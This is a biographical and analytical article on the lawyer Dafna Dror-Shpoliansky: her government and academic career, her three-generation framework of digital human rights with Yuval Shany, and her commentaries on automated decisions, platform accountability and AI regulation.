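# Dafna Dror-Shpoliansky: career and published work on digital human rights

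## Who is Dafna Dror-Shpoliansky, and what has her career been?

Dafna Dror-Shpoliansky, who also publishes as Dafna Dror, is a lawyer who studies how international human rights law should apply to life online. She advised the Israeli government on human rights law for about six years, then left around 2020 for doctoral research at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and a long stay at the University of Toronto. According to the Hebrew University profile *Dafna Dror*, the latest available, she is still a doctoral candidate and now works from Canada.

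She is known mostly for one article, *It's the End of the (Offline) World as We Know It* (2021), which she wrote with Yuval Shany, a professor of international law at the Hebrew University, for the *European Journal of International Law*. UN bodies have said for years that people must have the same rights online as offline. The article questions whether this principle protects people well enough, and sorts emerging digital human rights into three "generations". Scopus, a large index of academic literature, lists 38 citations of the article, but its coverage of law books and law reviews is patchy, so the true number is probably higher.

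International human rights law is the set of treaties, customary rules and supervisory bodies that oblige states to respect and protect individuals' rights. States take on most of these duties by ratifying treaties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is an important treaty for the internet because its Article 19(2) protects the right to seek, receive and impart information. Each of the main UN human rights treaties has a "treaty body", a committee of independent experts that examines the reports states must file on their own conduct and replies with criticism and recommendations. Much of the UN's output on the internet consists of resolutions by the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council, both made up of member states, and these have a weaker standing than treaties. Dror-Shpoliansky points out in an early blog post, *Time for Digital Rights*, that such resolutions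 are not generally binding, though they indicate what governments are willing to address.

This scheme mostly excludes companies. If a social network deletes a user's posts or sells her data, the classic treaties oblige the state to protect her but put no direct duty on the network. The scope of international human rights law is changing, however, and Shany argued in *Digital rights and the outer limits of international human rights law* (2023) that digital human rights are part of the reason. He discussed them alongside other changes, such as the application of a state's duties to people outside its territory.

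### From the Rwanda tribunal to the Ministry of Justice

Dror-Shpoliansky's earliest documented post was at the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, which the UN Security Council created in 1994 to try people responsible for the genocide there. According to the Federmann Cyber Security Center's *Dafna Dror-Shpoliansky*, she clerked in the tribunal's Chambers Support Section, the staff who assist the judges, while she was still a law student. The Hebrew University describes the post as a legal internship.

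Before entering government, she also worked in New York as a legal research extern in the Codification Division of the UN Office of Legal Affairs. The division's lawyers support the International Law Commission, the expert body that drafts treaties and tries to put unwritten rules of international law into writing. This work deals with how a widely held expectation becomes a legal rule, a question that also comes up in her later research on digital rights.

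Neither post has a published date. In an interview with the Federmann Cyber Security Center during the COVID-19 pandemic, soon after she moved to Toronto in 2020, she said she had spent six years as government counsel. She therefore probably joined the government around 2014, after working at the tribunal and the UN office.

Her government post was in the human rights department of the international law division, part of the Office of the Deputy Attorney General in Israel's Ministry of Justice. According to the Federmann Cyber Security Center, she advised on the human rights side of legislation, which in practice means checking whether a proposed law fits the treaties Israel has ratified. She also gave human rights advice for proceedings in the Supreme Court, where much human rights litigation against the Israeli state takes place, and worked on Israel's reports to the UN treaty bodies.

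No public list exists of the bills, cases or reports she handled, so nobody outside the ministry can tell how much of her work there concerned technology. She first learned human rights law as a government lawyer, who had to say what a treaty required and then account for the result to a committee in Geneva, whereas academics and campaigners usually start by using treaties as standards for judging governments.

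Shany was on the reviewing side of that process for most of the same period. He sat on the Human Rights Committee, the treaty body for the civil and political rights covenant, from 2013 to 2020 and chaired it in 2018 and 2019, according to the Federmann Cyber Security Center's *People* page. Committee members take no part in reviewing their own country. There is no record of how the two came to work together.

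### Research begun in government service

In the interview, Dror-Shpoliansky described her move into research as a new chapter in her career. She had started her research while she was still a government lawyer.

The best evidence of Dror-Shpoliansky's connection to Israel's Ministry of Justice is a disclaimer at the foot of her post *Time for Digital Rights*. She stated there that she wrote in a personal capacity and that the post did not necessarily reflect the views of the ministry or the Israeli government. The post is undated, but she treated a UN report of August 2018 as recent and linked to a newspaper article from that September, so she most likely wrote it in late 2018 or soon after. She also referred to "our Digital Rights Research" as work in progress, probably meaning *Re-conceptualizing Digital Rights*, a project that the Federmann Center's pages credit to her and Shany.

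In the notes to *Human Decision Maker*, a podcast episode about decisions made by algorithms, the Federmann Cyber Security Center introduced Dror-Shpoliansky as both legal counsel in the Deputy Attorney General's office and a fellow of the center. The other guests were two law professors, Helmut Aust of the Freie Universität Berlin and Alon Harel of the Hebrew University.

The center's Cyber Law Program, directed by Shany, includes both academics and practitioners, so such a double role was not unusual there. Cedric Sabbah, another of its researchers, was director of emerging technologies in the same Deputy Attorney General's office.

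On 14 June 2020, Dror and Shany (2020) presented a draft of the main article from this research in an online session of the Cyber Law Program. The draft was already titled *It's the End of the (offline) World as We Know it* and included the three generations. The journal published the final version almost a year and a half later. It seems fair to read the article as partly the work of a serving or very recent government lawyer, although it is unclear exactly when in 2020 Dror left the ministry.

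### Why she left practice, and what the thesis asks

In the interview with the Federmann Cyber Security Center, she said she moved from government to academic work because government work kept her within existing law. Her task had been to shape new laws and policies that agreed with rules already in force. Digital technology kept raising questions that the law did not yet answer, and she thought academic work left more room to invent answers.

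She said her years in the civil service had let her see two interests at once. Governments and law enforcement want to use advanced tools, which she counted as part of letting technology thrive, and somebody has to make sure that human rights safeguards exist once a tool is in use. She did not present the move as a break with her old employer's point of view. In the interview she kept returning to the balance between the two interests, though one could object that a former government lawyer will be too comfortable with the first. She closed by saying that human rights standards need not stop technology from advancing, and that the sooner they become part of new tools and systems, the better.

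She used the pandemic as her main example of why life online needs its own norms. It had moved work, schooling and much else onto digital platforms when, by her figure, almost half the world's population had no internet connection. She noted that the gap also exists between groups within a country, and mentioned older people, who may need training as much as a connection. She concluded that internet access could no longer be considered a peripheral right or a privilege, because people need it to exercise their other rights.

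Her doctoral thesis addresses the general problem behind that example. She said in the interview that it examines how international human rights law must develop to protect people effectively in the digital age, and whether this requires a new human rights "paradigm". New rights designed for the online world might be part of the answer, and she suggested that cyber security might be one.

Dror-Shpoliansky gave a slightly different version in *The Future of Human Rights in the Digital Age*, a summary for the Cyber Law Program. She began with the older idea of the internet as a separate social space that its users would run without government, citing its best-known statement, John Perry Barlow's 1996 "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace." She replied that the internet has since become part of nearly everything people do. She then asked whether the existing human rights framework is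 adequate, whether cyberspace needs new rights, and how anyone would apply and promote them when private companies are leading actors there. The Federmann Cyber Security Center's *Individual Research* page lists this project with studies of self-driving vehicles, cyber-attacks and the use of force, and the fine print of internet-connected devices.

The Hebrew University's later profile uses more cautious wording. In it, her research question is "whether, and how" international human rights law should be adapted, with no mention of new rights. That may only be because the biography is short, but it fits with her telling the interviewer that new digital rights were "one solution" and that the search for new models should not neglect the established human rights system. Readers who know only her 2021 article might expect her to advocate new rights more firmly than the thesis question suggests.

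She also told the interviewer why she thought the problem was hard. Private actors play a crucial role online, but human rights law addresses states. The internet also changes fast and crosses borders, which fits badly with the classic idea that each state is sovereign within its own territory. The first difficulty seems to have shaped her plans. After the doctorate, she hoped for a position where she could draw on her legal practice and research to bring human rights standards into private technology companies.

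### Toronto, the OECD and Manitoba

From 2020 to 2023 Dror-Shpoliansky, a doctoral student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, was a visiting student at the University of Toronto's Faculty of Law. She co-taught a course there called Public International Law and New Technologies, according to the Hebrew University. She was also a research assistant at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, which studies the social effects of new technology.

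Her profile lists a visiting fellowship at the "Center for Ethics of AI" in the same period. This is presumably the university's Centre for Ethics, which runs a talk series called Ethics of AI in Context. Dror-Shpoliansky and Shany (2022) presented their published article online in that series on 1 March 2022, under the same title, *It's the End of the (Offline) World as We Know It*.

She has also advised the OECD, the Paris-based organisation through which mostly wealthy countries coordinate economic policy, as a consultant on rights in the digital age. The consultancy has no published dates, but it very likely relates to *Rights in the digital age*, a policy paper the OECD published in December 2022. With her background, she was returning to familiar work, since the OECD's readers are governments that have to make decisions.

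Dror-Shpoliansky's most recent position is as an affiliated researcher at the University of Manitoba's Marcel A. Desautels Centre for Private Enterprise and the Law. Torrie, Jonsson and Schmidt, in *Desautels Review of Private Enterprise & Law*, describe the centre as bringing together business, law and the humanities as they relate to family-controlled and other private firms. The link to her work on UN human rights law is probably the duties of companies. In February 2024, the university's news service, UM Today, reported in *Desautels Centre shares inaugural Report on Business Law and Private Enterprise* that the centre's first report covered artificial intelligence and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard for how firms should treat people's rights. It is unknown whether she contributed to that report.

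### Her present role

The latest firm evidence of her work is her Hebrew University profile. It is undated, but almost certainly from 2023 or later, because it describes her Toronto years as over. At that point she was a doctoral candidate in the university's law faculty, was in Canada, and held the Manitoba affiliation. The university's *Research Fellows* page, also undated, lists her and Amir Cahane, who works on surveillance, as the two research fellows of Three Generations of Digital Human Rights, a project Shany leads with European Research Council funding.

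Her position at the Federmann Center is less certain. The center's current people page, updated since April 2025, does not list her, but her project is still on its list of individual research. She may have left the center, or her affiliation may have moved to the newer project.

As of December 2026, searches under both forms of her name turn up no completed thesis and no later job, at a technology company or elsewhere. This is weak evidence that she has not finished, because universities can be slow to put dissertations online and people often change jobs without announcing it. Her public biographies do not name her doctoral supervisor or the university where she took her first law degree. The supervisor may be Shany, who is her co-author and heads the project, but no public source confirms this.

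## What did she and Yuval Shany argue about human rights online?

*It's the End of the (Offline) World as We Know It* (2021) takes issue with the UN Human Rights Council's July 2012 affirmation that "the same rights that people have offline must also be protected online". The Council repeated this in 2014, 2016 and 2018, and the General Assembly used similar wording in at least five resolutions between 2013 and 2020. Shany lists those resolutions in *Digital rights and the outer limits of international human rights law*. In the 2021 article's abstract, Dror-Shpoliansky and Shany call this position "normative equivalency". They propose a framework with three layers instead: old rights radically reinterpreted, new rights, and new holders of rights and duties.

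### Why "the same rights" might fall short

Normative equivalency is useful because a government that accepts it cannot easily claim that human rights law does not apply online. Dror-Shpoliansky noted in her blog post *Time for Digital Rights* that the resolutions also ask states to deal with the interception and sale of personal data, online incitement, the harassment of human rights defenders and the deliberate blocking of information.

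Dror-Shpoliansky and Shany's main objection to equivalency is that it treats digital technology as a new tool or arena for exercising old rights and powers. They call this its "major flaw" because, they argue, digital space has given rise to "a new human condition". *Reflections about the Sameness of Human Rights Online and Offline* (Crnić Grotić, Maslo Čerkić and colleagues, 2024) quotes the key passage.

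If a social network is only a tool, something like a faster printing press, lawyers can apply the rules for newspapers with small changes. But if it is part of a new human condition, they have to start from problems that hardly existed before, such as a search engine that shows a person's old bankruptcy whenever somebody searches her name.

In early 2018 the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy had already called equivalency a "hopelessly inadequate approach" to protecting privacy. Dror-Shpoliansky quoted this in her blog post, and Shany used the phrase again in 2023. The two authors extend the rapporteur's criticism, which was only about privacy, to human rights in general.

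Shany's 2023 article adds the more practical worry that if human rights bodies keep applying rights that fit badly, they leave people under-protected and tell governments and technology companies that they can carry on as before. But if lawyers declare the old rights unsuitable before any new ones exist, internet users may have neither set of rights to rely on.

A defender of equivalency could reasonably reply that the sentence is too general to do the harm Dror-Shpoliansky and Shany describe. *The Emergence of (New) Digital Human Rights*, a book chapter on European and UN initiatives, reads the 2012 resolution as confirming that all human rights apply online in principle, while still allowing the internet's peculiarities to be taken into account. On that reading, equivalency is compatible with a lot of reinterpretation. The remaining disagreement is then about whether people have needs online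 that no interpretation of an existing right can meet.

### The three generations

The word "generations" echoes a well-known scheme by the jurist Karel Vasak, who in 1977 sorted human rights into three generations. Shany links Vasak's generations to the revolutions against absolute monarchs, the rise of the welfare state and decolonisation. In his 2023 article, he describes the digital generations as three sets of responses to new technology. All three can be under way at once, so they are not historical periods in the same sense. Dror-Shpoliansky and Shany also call them "modalities" in their abstract. The examples that follow are from Shany's 2023 article, which he wrote without her.

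Reinterpretation keeps the name of an existing right but changes much of its content. The main example is freedom of expression. Human rights bodies used to be sceptical of governments that regulated speech, because information was scarce and the remedy was more of it. Online there is too much information, and harmful material can crowd out useful material. States and international bodies have therefore encouraged platforms to moderate what users post, and some UN experts now argue for limits on speech more forcefully than before.

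The right to privacy has changed just as much. Lawyers first used it to keep intruders out of the home and other intimate spaces, then to protect personal data. They now increasingly use it to protect any identifiable information, including public information from which someone could infer private facts. The theory behind it has also changed, from a right to be left alone to a right to control one's data and resist manipulation. Shany concedes that such a right may continue the offline one "in name only".

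The new rights are those with no close offline parallel. Besides Internet access and freedom from automated decisions, Shany mentions "informational self-determination", a person's control over how personal information represents her online. German constitutional law has included a right of that name since 1983, so "new" means new to international human rights law.

The last generation changes who holds rights and who owes duties. Shany suggests that an online person could have rights separate from those of the human who created it, much as a company has rights separate from its shareholders'. He also wants internet service providers, platforms and other technology companies to owe duties directly. Such rules might cover digital legacy, meaning what happens to a person's accounts and data after death.

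Rights for digital persons and direct duties for companies are the most radical part of the scheme because they would change the existing human rights system. Governments can put the reinterpreted and new rights into effect within that system.

The line between a reinterpreted right and a new one is less clear. Shany places Internet access in both categories, since some people derive it from freedom of expression and others treat it as independent. He says the difference is partly nominal, because it depends on whether lawyers invoke an existing right. A skilful enough interpreter could probably derive most new rights from an old treaty. Shany (2025) later considered how far interpretation can extend the treaties in *How far can you go?*

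### The case for a right to Internet access

The 2021 article concentrates on new rights, and Dror-Shpoliansky and Shany chose two as prototypes. Shany restates the argument for Internet access this way: people need a connection to enjoy many other rights and interests, far beyond the traditional right to seek, receive and impart information. Dror-Shpoliansky argued much the same in her pandemic interview.

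Whether internet access is a separate right or only part of free expression makes some practical difference. If a government shuts down the internet before an election, freedom of expression already covers this well, because the state has interfered with speech and must justify itself. But if a village has never had a connection because no company finds it profitable to build one, a complaint about free expression seems weak, since nobody has censored the villagers. A separate right to access would give them a clearer claim on the state, although it would not settle how fast the connection must be or who should pay for it.

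The idea dates back to at least 2011, when a coalition of mainly campaigners and academics put Internet access into Article 1 of its Charter of Human Rights and Principles for the Internet. *The Emergence of (New) Digital Human Rights* describes Internet access as the only new right in that document. The chapter also shows that governments and UN officials are still far from accepting this right. The UN human rights office has reported that Internet shutdowns damage many rights besides free expression, which is close to Dror-Shpoliansky and Shany's argument. But its report mentions international commitments to universal access without calling access a human right.

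A standard objection to adding rights of this kind is that if activists and lawyers call everything desirable a "human right", the term loses the moral force that makes it useful. *Human Rights as Protections of a Minimally Decent Human Life* reports that critics often cite Internet access, or high-quality access, as something handy but not essential. That was easier to argue before 2020. The argument still has some force against a right to fast broadband, but much less against a right to any connection at all in a country where people must apply for benefits or enrol their children online.

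### The case against decisions by machine alone

The other prototype is the right not to be subject to an automated decision. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* notes that it is also called the "right to a human decision". Its status as a human right is disputed. In Shany's 2023 version, the right applies only to important matters.

He offers two justifications. People have an interest in being free from arbitrary, unaccountable power exercised through an algorithm. They also have an interest in existing "in a non-datafied form", that is, as more than the data about them.

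The accountability argument fits a general test for new rights that Shany had suggested in *Digital Human Rights*, a 2019 newsletter editorial. He wrote that offline rights grew out of an imbalance of power between governments and the governed and a history of oppression and neglect of basic needs, and that similar conditions could justify digital rights. Someone who is refused a loan or a visa by an automated system is clearly on the weaker side of such an imbalance. The test supports a right to Internet access less directly, because people without a connection are more often neglected than oppressed.

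The editorial also includes a difficult question about this right from a workshop on automated decisions, which the Hebrew University's Cyber Law Program and a University of Essex project held in London in May 2019. The question was whether people would have a right to a human decision-maker even if machines made objectively better decisions, with fewer mistakes and less bias. If so, the right must protect something other than accuracy.

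The law professor Alon Harel has suggested what he calls a right to "unbelong," an interest in not having others treat you as one more member of a group with the same statistical profile.

### An illustration: a refused benefit

An invented case shows what the new right might add. A woman applies for a disability allowance in a state that has ratified the main human rights treaties. The welfare agency's program compares her file with thousands of past claims, scores hers as probably invalid and sends her a refusal without any official reading the file. The analysis below is also an illustration, not a summary of the article.

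Her most obvious right is the right to social security. Langford (2020) cites Article 9 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which recognises this right for everyone, in *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, an article on automated decisions and human rights. Article 9 helps her argue that she should have the allowance, but it does not settle who or what may decide her claim.

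Article 17 of the civil and political rights covenant bars arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. It would help her if the agency had fed the program her location history or shopping records without a proper legal basis. If the program used only the form she filled in and the agency's own files, it would probably help her little.

The right to equality helps an applicant if the program turns down women, or members of an ethnic minority, more often without good reason. To show this, she would need figures about other applicants, which the agency has. The program may also have marked her down for something that discrimination law does not usually cover, such as having moved house three times in two years.

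Her best existing protection is the right to a fair hearing. The Human Rights Committee reads Article 14 of the same covenant as covering disputes over social security benefits, so she should be able to take the refusal to an independent tribunal, where a person would finally look at her case. But she has to appeal first, possibly after months without the money, and it is hard to rebut a score that nobody can explain to her.

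With a right to a human decision, a woman refused an allowance by a computer program would only have to show that the program decided alone. She would not need to prove misuse of data, discrimination or even a mistake, and an official would have to decide her claim from the start. The right would not guarantee her the allowance, though, because the official might refuse her again, and might be more careless or prejudiced than the program.

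Harel's idea explains why she might object even to an accurate score, since the agency based its refusal on what it knew about other people. But benefit rules always sort people into groups, such as by age or income. Langford cites a 1986 study that treated the British Nationality Act as a problem in logic. If the agency's program only applied fixed rules like those, the complaint about statistical profiles would mostly disappear, but the complaint about accountability would remain because someone should still have to answer for the refusal.

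The strength of the right therefore matters a lot, and existing proposals differ on it. In 2016 a group of mainly German experts drafted a digital rights charter for the EU that would let everyone have a person review an automated decision. In 2021 the lawyer and author Ferdinand von Schirach proposed that a human being must take every major decision. His rule would involve an official in the woman's case from the start, while the experts' rule would give her a review after the refusal, which is closer to the appeal she already has.

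If she lived in the EU, she would also have Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. But it exempts decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards, and a welfare agency could well rely on that exemption. An international right with the same exemption would add much less to her protection than its name suggests.

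### From three questions to three generations

Dror-Shpoliansky had set out most of this structure in *Time for Digital Rights*, about three years before the journal published the article. She wrote that the research focused on three issues. The first was how to adjust existing rights, for instance how to weigh a person's wish to have old information erased against other people's right to find it. The second was whether the "same rights" were enough or people needed new ones designed for the online world. The third was whether the law should recognise new legal persons.

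The discussion of legal persons differs most from the later article. She asked whether a "digital person" was an extension of the human being or an independent entity, and used dead users' accounts as an example, because internet companies generally refuse to give relatives full access to them. She was also concerned that if nobody can trace an online entity to a human being or a company, there is nobody to sue for the damage it does. She reported a proposal to give such entities legal personhood, as the law has done with companies and ships.

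She left all three questions open. She and Shany were just as tentative in *Re-conceptualizing Digital Rights*, a short description of their joint study. They planned to examine whether the human rights system needed particular digital rights and, if so, how to define them and how broad they should be.

By 2021 she and Shany had turned the questions into a proposal that gave companies a much larger place. In the blog post, the only new duties she mentioned were those a digital person might "perhaps" have. She noted that a UN expert on free expression was paying attention to the private sector, but did not suggest that human rights law should bind companies directly. The 2021 abstract refers to "new right and duty holders", and Shany's later summary lists service providers and platforms among the duty holders.

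In his 2019 editorial, Shany wrote that he and "Ms. Dafna Dror" were mapping three generations of digital human rights, and he already listed new right and duty holders among them. The editorial has no printed date, but he mentioned an upcoming September workshop on encryption, which took place on 23 September 2019 according to the Federmann Cyber Security Center's *The Right to Encryption*. So the two had added duty holders within about a year of her post. It is unknown which of them suggested it, though the project summary Dror-Shpoliansky wrote for the center also stressed private companies.

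Shany explains the addition in his 2023 article. Companies, he writes, often affect people's digital rights more than governments do, because they decide who can reach a website, what happens to personal data and which posts stay up. A company that operates worldwide may also depend very little on any one state, which limits what that state can make it do.

The list of new rights also changed. In the blog post, Dror-Shpoliansky's examples were the right to be forgotten, online access and cyber security. By 2021, one of the two prototypes concerned automated decisions, which she had not listed in the post. The London workshop is a likely reason for the change.

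### Is technology only a means?

In the same post, she described what she called the more "traditional" approach, which objects to the whole idea of digital rights. On this view, technology is usually a means of protecting human rights, not an end in itself. A good internet connection may show that a state is meeting its existing obligations, but nobody has a right to the connection itself. When a government shuts down the internet, it already violates freedom of expression, so lawyers don't need a new right to call the shutdown a violation.

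Dror-Shpoliansky and Shany's claim about a new human condition is one reason to think the internet is more than a tool. If people work, study and deal with the state online, "tool" seems too weak a word. But this shows only that the internet is very important, which a means can also be. Dror-Shpoliansky and Shany themselves seem to treat it as a means when they argue that people need access in order to enjoy other rights.

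They could reply that human rights law already protects some means to other rights. The UN committee on economic, social and cultural rights, in a comment that Crnić Grotić and colleagues quote, describes education as a human right in itself and also as "an indispensable means of realizing other human rights". The comparison is imperfect, because most people think education is worth having for its own sake. A defendant's right to a lawyer is a closer match, since its value lies almost wholly in making the trial fair. But that right is part of the right to a fair trial, and a traditionalist would likewise treat Internet access as part of freedom of expression.

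Internet access serves too many rights to belong to any one of them. A person may need it for schooling, for medical care or to claim a benefit, and none of these is mainly a matter of expression. This is a good reason to treat access as a separate right, at least while the internet remains the only practical way to do these things.

The objection largely doesn't apply to the right to a human decision, because nobody who claims that right is asking for technology. The woman in the example wants a person to consider her case, which is a demand about how the state treats her. A traditionalist would have to argue instead that the right to a fair hearing already gives her enough protection. That may well be true for someone who is able to wait for an appeal and can find out why the program refused her.

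## What has she written about AI and technology companies?

Since the 2021 article, Dror-Shpoliansky has mostly written short commentaries on particular events, such as a leak from Facebook or a new treaty. In them, she tends to check whether the law applies to private companies and whether it gives people a human decision-maker. None of her titles on the *Publications* page of the Three Generations of Digital Human Rights concerns catastrophic AI risk or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

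Her interest in decisions made by machines began before these pieces. The podcast episode *Human Decision Maker* dealt with algorithms that help managers choose employees and judges reach verdicts. In its notes, the Federmann Cyber Security Center writes that an algorithm is as biased as its training data and its programming. The episode is undated, but it probably predates her move to Toronto in 2020, since the notes introduce her as a government lawyer. They don't include a transcript or attribute any particular view to her.

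### The Facebook Papers

In autumn 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, leaked internal documents suggesting that senior managers knew the company's services caused harm and did not deal with it. Dror-Shpoliansky responded in *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle?*, a post for the Federmann Cyber Security Center. The post is undated, but she says Haugen's October testimony to US senators took place the previous month, so she must have written it in November 2021, around the time her article with Shany came out.

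She wrote most about XCheck, short for "cross check". Facebook used AI software to remove posts that broke its rules, but the software sometimes removed legitimate posts by famous people. XCheck began as a safeguard against those mistakes. It grew into a "white list" of accounts that Facebook exempted from its rules altogether, about 8 million by her figure. Some of these users took advantage of the exemption to post hate speech and incitement.

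In one case, an exempt user posted a nude photo of a woman without her consent. Facebook looked for other ways to handle the matter instead of removing the photo at once, and it never closed the account. Dror-Shpoliansky wrote that people reposted the photo 50 million times and viewed it 16 billion times. The second number is about twice the world's population, so it is more likely a count of views of exempt users' posts in general than of this one photo.

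She concluded that Facebook's code was becoming the prevailing law, "a law before which not all users are equal". People normally claim equality before the law from a state, so by applying the phrase to a company's rules, she was treating Facebook as a kind of government. The same thinking is behind her and Shany's proposal to make companies duty holders.

The woman in the photo could get little help from international law. Dror-Shpoliansky called the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights the most relevant instrument, but objected that they contain no precise provision ordering a company to stop developing or selling a product that harms its users or democratic values. Her description is fair, because the principles expect companies to stop causing harm, but only in general terms.

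She found a similar gap in the protection of whistleblowers. Treaties protect them only in particular fields, mainly corruption and working conditions, and none covers an employee who reports that a private company's product violates human rights. She inferred that people like Haugen had no legal protection if a technology company sued them. Her conclusion goes too far, because national or regional law may protect a whistleblower where treaties do not. The EU, for example, had adopted a directive in 2019 that covers reports about privacy and product safety.

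Her proposals are brief. She suggested a "hybrid" definition of private entities, which would treat a company like Facebook as neither an ordinary private business nor public infrastructure and so strengthen its human rights obligations. She also suggested regulating products, or perhaps only certain aspects of them, somewhat as the EU's draft AI law would. The draft set requirements for AI systems according to their use, regardless of who made them. The advantage is presumably that a regulator could act on a harmful product without first deciding what sort of entity Facebook is.

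XCheck does not fit this idea well, however. The problem was less a defect in the moderation software than managers' decision not to apply its results to some people. A regulator who tested only the software would have missed this, so the rules would also have to cover how a company uses its product. Her argument also has some tension, because she wrote that government regulation was "not enough" and then took an act of government regulation as her model.

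Much of the EU's response to problems like XCheck came later in a different law, the Digital Services Act, which since 2023 has required the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to fundamental rights. The law binds companies directly, as she wanted, but only for their services in the EU.

In 2023 she wrote about company responsibility again, in a Hebrew post on *Twitter v. Taamneh*. CORDIS's record for *Three Generations of Digital Human Rights* lists the post under her name alone. In that case, the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely because the Islamic State used their services. She mainly argued that the law needs forms of accountability designed for the misuse of social networks.

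### Her part in the OECD paper

The OECD published *Rights in the digital age* on 14 December 2022, the first day of a meeting of ministers on digital policy in Gran Canaria. It very likely grew out of three workshops that the OECD and the Spanish government held that year, since the first had the same title.

Dror-Shpoliansky probably worked on the OECD paper *Rights in the digital age*, but the evidence is too weak to establish that she was its sole or main author. At least one automatically compiled index lists "Dafna Dror" as the author, and her consultancy was on the same subject. The catalogue entry lists only the OECD, but this is poor evidence against her. *Putting people first in digital transformation* by Beauvais, Bianco and colleagues (2022), a background paper for the same meeting, credits five writers in its foreword, yet its recommended citation also gives only the OECD.

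The paper's three case studies are freedom of expression, privacy and Internet access, according to the OECD abstract. The first two were also the subject of the June workshop, where participants discussed how the content of these rights is changing and how governments can enforce them without inviting abuse. The three cases fit the 2021 typology well, since expression and privacy are Shany's main examples of reinterpreted rights and Internet access is one of the two prototypes of a new right. This match adds little to the evidence about authorship, because almost anyone writing on the subject would pick the same cases.

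The OECD used a looser category than Dror-Shpoliansky and Shany, one that included constitutional rights and "domestically protected interests" alongside internationally recognised human rights. A government could therefore accept everything in the OECD's paper about Internet access without agreeing that access is a human right. The OECD continued this work in a later report, *Shaping a rights-oriented digital transformation*, which also covers developments in technology and policy.

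### The US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House science office published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, under President Biden. The white paper sets out five principles for automated systems that can affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. These systems should be safe and effective, not discriminate, and protect personal data. People should know when a system is in use and how it contributed to a decision about them, and where appropriate they should be able to have a person decide instead.

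Cahane and Dror-Shpoliansky (2023) reviewed the blueprint in *זכויות אדם בבינה מלאכותית?* ("Human Rights in Artificial Intelligence?"), written for an Israeli law journal's website. They acknowledged that the blueprint was not binding, but thought its language of rights mattered. They argued that ethical principles are vague and open to convenient interpretation, whereas rights belong to an established body of norms that courts can usually enforce. They also noted that President Trump's 2019 executive order on AI did not contain the word "ethics", so a "bill of rights" was a considerable change of tone.

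They conceded that the change was limited, because despite its title the blueprint lists "principles" and never states a "right to" anything. This weakens their argument more than they seem to acknowledge. If rights are better than ethics because courts can enforce them, calling an unenforceable document a bill of rights achieves little.

On discrimination, they welcomed the blueprint's emphasis on the people who design, develop and operate a system. Under the blueprint, these people would test for unequal effects before release and while the system is in use. Discrimination law mostly applies after discrimination has happened and depends on someone noticing it, which is hard when the bias is inside software. The blueprint gives the example of a health-care algorithm that consistently disadvantaged Black patients.

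To support this point, Cahane and Dror-Shpoliansky cited a talk that Dror-Shpoliansky gave to the European Society of International Law in August 2022, *From Digital Ethics to Human Rights by Design*. Its subtitle refers to a "constructive approach" to building international human rights law into AI technology. "By design" probably follows the older idea of privacy by design, in which engineers protect personal data from the start. The talk fits her hope of working on human rights standards inside technology companies.

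She and her co-author also liked the blueprint's principle of a human alternative. They judged it broader than Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They noted that the EU's draft AI law relied on risk management in high-risk cases and did not give people an automatic right to a human decision. They were struck that the blueprint's examples included automated content moderation. The US has traditionally left platforms alone in this area, so even a non-binding suggestion that users might be entitled to a human moderator could be read as a challenge to that policy.

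They viewed Israel's approach less favorably than the blueprint. A 2022 Israeli policy paper, which Dror-Shpoliansky's former ministry helped produce, recommended some of the same principles but presented them only as ethical principles. It also discussed regulating only the private sector, while the blueprint covered public bodies as well.

They suggested that the blueprint might be an early sign of tighter American regulation. Biden's broad executive order on AI in October 2023 seemed to support this, but Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The blueprint had never had legal force, so it did not need to be repealed. In *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, Shany (2025) extended the idea of an AI bill of rights to the international level.

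### Credit scores and human decisions

In early 2024 Dror-Shpoliansky and Cahane wrote about a case in which the right to a human decision already had some legal force. *ECJ ruling on SCHUFA scoring system*, another post for the Federmann center, concerns a December 2023 judgment of the European Court of Justice. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to banks. A woman the court called OQ was refused a loan and asked SCHUFA to explain her score. The company outlined its method but would not disclose which data it had used or how it had weighted them.

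The court ruled that SCHUFA's score was itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. SCHUFA had argued that Article 22, which covers only decisions, did not apply to it because the bank decided who got a loan. Had the court agreed, neither company would have had to answer for the score under Article 22, since SCHUFA did not grant loans and the bank did not calculate scores.

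Dror-Shpoliansky and Cahane concluded that a company cannot claim to have a human in charge if that person substantially relies on the machine's result. They thought the ruling had revived the "somewhat dormant" Article 22 of the GDPR. They also noticed that OQ had not asked for a human decision-maker. OQ wanted information, and Article 22 was useful to her mainly as a way to get it, because the GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision.

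The ruling depends heavily on the finding that banks almost always followed a low score. If a bank overrode the score in, say, one case out of five, the result would be much less certain, and an applicant would need the bank's own figures to argue that it relied on the score. The authors expected future disputes to depend, similarly, on whether human overseers can really use their power to disregard or stop a system.

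That power comes from Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including credit scoring. The Act was still a draft when they wrote. It entered into force in August 2024, but an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). In late 2026, a person in OQ's position therefore still has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

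### The Council of Europe's AI convention

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty devoted to AI. Dror-Shpoliansky reviewed the treaty in *The Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* before it opened for signature that September.

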